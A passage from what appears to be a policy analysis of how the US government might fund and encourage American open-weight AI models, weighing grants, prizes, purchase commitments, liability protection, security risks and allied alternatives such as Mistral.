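Some developers use revenue-sharing licences to try to recover more of the cost. Lambert considers it crucial to find out whether these licences work, because that will determine whether such releases continue. The market looks too small to support many of them. If American companies spend $35 billion a year on models and 4% of that goes to open ones, the hosts of open models take in about $1.4 billion in total. A developer that received 20% of that total would earn $280 million, less than the cost of the model in the example. Sales abroad would help, and the market is growing, but several developers have to share it.

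The supply is also unpredictable. Amazon closed its laboratory for artificial general intelligence in July 2026, and few people expected a new model from it four months later. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) cites such one-off, voluntary releases as a main reason developers choose Chinese models. Before retraining a model, Anysphere, for example, would want to know that it could repeat the work on a better base the next year.

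### Grants and public computing

A grant pays for researchers and computers before there is a model to sell. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Ai2 $75 million to develop fully open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million (Ai2, 2025). Jon Peddie Research says the project will last five years, so the combined funding is about $30 million a year, including $15 million from the government.

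The ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American open models, calls for a much larger effort. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* proposes at least one American laboratory that focuses on open models and has 10,000 or more leading GPUs. A later version on the project's website proposes several such laboratories and notes that China already has at least five developers whose open models match or beat the best American one.

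The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also endorsed open-weight models and called for giving academics and start-ups better access to large computers, but Congress would have to provide the money. The House chairmen now want the administration to let American developers of open-weight models use federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

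#### What would one laboratory cost?

In 2025 Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $100 million, Slashdot reports. "At least" is important here. At $3 per GPU per hour, the rent used in the self-hosting example, $100 million pays for less than five months. A full year costs:

10,000 GPUs × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $263 million

If the laboratory also employs 150 people at an average of $500,000 each, the total is about $338 million a year.

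The final training run would use only a small part of this. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could repeat that run in 43 days, for about $31 million. The rest of the year would be spent on experiments, failed runs and further training. A model that could compete with Kimi K3.1 Pro might well need a larger run.

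The current award to Ai2 would cover about 9% of this laboratory's budget. That is a sensible size for a research project, but it is unlikely to produce a model that Anysphere would choose over Kimi. The $4.98 billion estimated for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment would fund the laboratory for almost 15 years.

That comparison leaves out several reasons the laboratory may be less of a bargain than it looks. Replacing a radio certainly removes it, but the laboratory might spend $338 million and produce a model nobody wants. Even a good model wouldn't by itself remove Qwen from a power company's software. The removal programme will also end, while a laboratory has to keep producing new models, probably at rising cost. A better comparison would measure how much use of Chinese technology each dollar would displace, but there is no good estimate of that.

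Grants can also fail by rewarding effort instead of results. Ai2's models are unusually useful to scientists, who can examine the training data, but a furniture retailer wants a model that writes good summaries. Federal computing could be spread so thinly among universities that none could train a large model. And a grant that only makes training cheaper doesn't change the laboratory's second decision, whether to publish the finished model. In the example, the laboratory would still earn $320 million more by keeping the model closed, so the grant has to require publication.

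### Prizes and purchase commitments

The government pays a prize only if somebody succeeds. It could offer $300 million to the first American developer to publish a permissively licensed model that matches the best Chinese one.

The trouble is that different developers need very different amounts. The AI laboratory in the example would give up $320 million by publishing, so a $300 million prize wouldn't persuade it. The chip maker would publish without a prize and collect the money anyway. A start-up with no other business would have to raise $300 million first. If it expected to earn $80 million from the published model and had a one-in-three chance of winning, the prize would have to exceed:

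($300 million − $80 million) ÷ ⅓ = $660 million

The government would also have to decide what counts as matching a Chinese model. If it used public tests, developers could train for them and win with a model that disappoints in practice. Even when developers haven't done this, tests can give conflicting results, as they did for Ergo and Kimi. CAISI could keep a set of tasks secret and change it each time, which would cost very little compared with the prize.

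A purchase commitment pays for use as well as quality. In 2009, donors promised $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, so manufacturers could build factories knowing that somebody would pay for the doses. The government could similarly promise the developer of a qualifying open model a fixed sum for every million tokens that firms process with it.

Doses are easier to count than tokens, though. A developer could run an agent all night just to generate tokens and bill the government for them. Paying by download would be worse, since automated tests already inflate the counts. A safer method is to buy a fixed amount of computing for real government work, so that an agency can see what it's paying for.

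### Making the government a customer

The chairmen also want the president to direct agencies to use American open-weight models. They argue that this would make private companies more confident in the models. It might, because an agency has to check a model's security before using it and could publish the results. A bank considering Ergo could then start from that assessment.

The administration seems to share this aim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress on 15 September that the United States needs more open-source AI to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

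A government buying preference would support open models only if it applied specifically to them and their developers received some of the money. A rule that agencies must buy American AI doesn't help if they can satisfy it with closed models such as Claude or GPT. Under a permissive licence, the money goes to the host, so if agencies spent $200 million a year running GPT-OSS on AWS, OpenAI would receive none of it. Under a licence like Ergo's, with a 20% share of that spending, the developer would receive $40 million, which is useful but far below the cost of the next model. The government could instead pay the developer directly for adapting and maintaining the model.

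The preference could also lead agencies to choose a poor model because it is domestic. It should therefore apply only if an open model does well enough on the agency's own work. Otherwise employees will avoid the official tool, and companies will conclude that the model is poor.

A bill from Representative Gabe Evans would help firms choose a model without buying anything for them. It would require the Commerce Department to identify what prevents firms from adopting American open models and to publish comparisons of the cost, performance and adoption of American models and models from foreign adversaries. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). A good comparison would be worth more to the retailer than a small subsidy, because testing a new model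 costs the retailer far more than the tokens do.

### Legal protection in return for weights

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has to worry that courts or regulators might hold it responsible for them years later. A law could specify which tests to perform before publishing, and protect developers that perform them properly from liability for crimes other people commit with the model. Such a law would cost the government almost nothing, but a careless version would leave victims without compensation. Because the law wouldn't make publishing profitable, it would mainly help companies like Nvidia and Amazon, which already want to publish.

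The leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In a more ambitious proposal, the Manhattan Institute would have Congress grant this protection only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

If laboratories published the weights of their existing models after a fixed delay, the training would already be paid for, and Anysphere would know when to expect the next model. How well the published models could compete would depend heavily on the delay. To match Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December, Anthropic would have had to publish Claude Fable 5.1 about three months after launching it, while customers were still paying for it. After six months, a laboratory would be publishing a model roughly as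 good as Ergo. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Amazon counts as a previous-generation model, already scores below both Ergo and GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA.

So a schedule that suits the laboratories would probably produce models that firms no longer need, and one that suits Anysphere might cost the laboratories more than the antitrust protection is worth. Congress would also have to limit the protection carefully, because if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used their security meetings to discuss prices, the retailer could pay more for closed models.

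### Would American open models help attackers?

Open weights help criminals and foreign governments as well as firms. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October report in which GLM-5.3 exploited the delay between the publication of a Firefox security fix and the update that delivers it to users. The model identified the flaw from the fix and built working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The House committees estimate that removing a model's safeguards against requests for such attacks takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

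Attackers already have GLM-5.3, so it is fair to argue, as many do, that publishing an American model no better at hacking would give them little new. That argument doesn't cover a more capable model, which a programme designed to overtake China would be trying to produce. If both countries justify each release by pointing to the other's last one, the models available to attackers will keep improving.

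But most firms don't need those abilities. A model can write good summaries or review contracts without being able to break into a browser. The government could require CAISI to test models before publication as a condition of funding, and refuse to fund the release of any model that would give attackers substantially more help than they can already get. Developers could also leave some dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for a user to reverse than a trained refusal. This works better for biological weapons than for hacking, because a model that is good at fixing code will usually be fairly good at finding flaws in it.

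Foreign rivals would benefit too, since a Chinese developer could train its next model on Ergo's outputs without opening fake accounts. It gains little from doing so while its own model is better, but the benefit would grow if American open models took the lead. The US government would then have to decide whether getting firms everywhere to use American models matters more than keeping Chinese developers from learning from them.

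### Paying companies for what they would do anyway

Amazon published Ergo without any of these incentives, and Nvidia has released a series of Nemotron models. A subsidy for every strong open model would therefore pay some companies to do what they had already planned. The cost of each extra model is:

cost per extra model = subsidy per model ÷ share of models that depend on the subsidy

If the government pays $100 million for each of four models, and developers would have released three of them anyway, it spends $400 million to get one extra model. That is more than the annual budget of the laboratory in the earlier example.

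The government can reduce this waste by paying for things that companies rarely provide. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) reports that even Nvidia publishes only part of the data behind Nemotron. Training data would help outsiders look for the causes of problems like R1's insecure code. Many firms would care more about a promise to maintain a model for three years and a licence they could understand without a lawyer than about training data.

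### Will firms use a model that is three months behind?

Many firms will choose an older domestic model if it does their work well enough, and summarising complaints doesn't require the newest one. GPT-OSS still led the large open models in downloads nine months after its release. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive work like this, and presents their future as depending more on economics than on ability.

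Demanding users are harder to satisfy. Interconnects describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated" in a few models, so the second-best coding model may get much less than a proportionate share of customers. But which model ranks second depends on the type of work. In Amazon's private programming test, Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task, while Kimi K3.1 Pro took 21.7 minutes and cost $1.58. As in the earlier example, we can assume that a programmer spends $40 worth of time reviewing each attempt, leaving out later repairs.

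| Success rates taken from | Ergo, per finished task | Kimi K3.1 Pro, per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private test | $63 | $71 |
| DeepSWE | $56 | $53 |

Ergo is 11% cheaper with one set of success rates and 5% more expensive with the other. A company like DoorDash, which tests models on its own code, could easily find that Ergo suits it better. For firms worried about letters from Congress, paying 5% more for an American model would be a small expense.

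To change which models most firms use, incentives have to produce a domestic open model that is cheap to run and good enough, though not necessarily the world's best, and then replace it before it becomes obsolete. Firms like Anysphere are an exception because they need the newest models.

### Could Mistral or another allied developer fill the gap?

An American firm that wants to avoid Chinese models can also choose a French one, Mistral's Large 4, which was released in 2026. Raschka (2026) gives it 26.0 on the Intelligence Index in early November, well below Ergo's 38. It scores much higher on office work (40.6) than on coding (18.9), so it would probably serve the retailer well, but Anysphere would have little use for it.

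Governments outside the United States have also funded models directly. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A joint programme could combine several countries' computers and spread the cost. If five governments shared the $338 million laboratory equally, each would pay about $68 million a year. They would have to agree on which languages, industries and safety tests to prioritise, and each would probably want to host the laboratory.

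American policy offers little support for models like Mistral's. Evans' bill would promote only models developed and offered by US persons, so the Commerce Department would compare Chinese models with Ergo but not promote Mistral's as an alternative. That makes sense if the aim is to help American developers, but a French model on an American server would work just as well for getting DeepSeek out of sensitive systems. Mistral also gives the retailer in Lyon a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.
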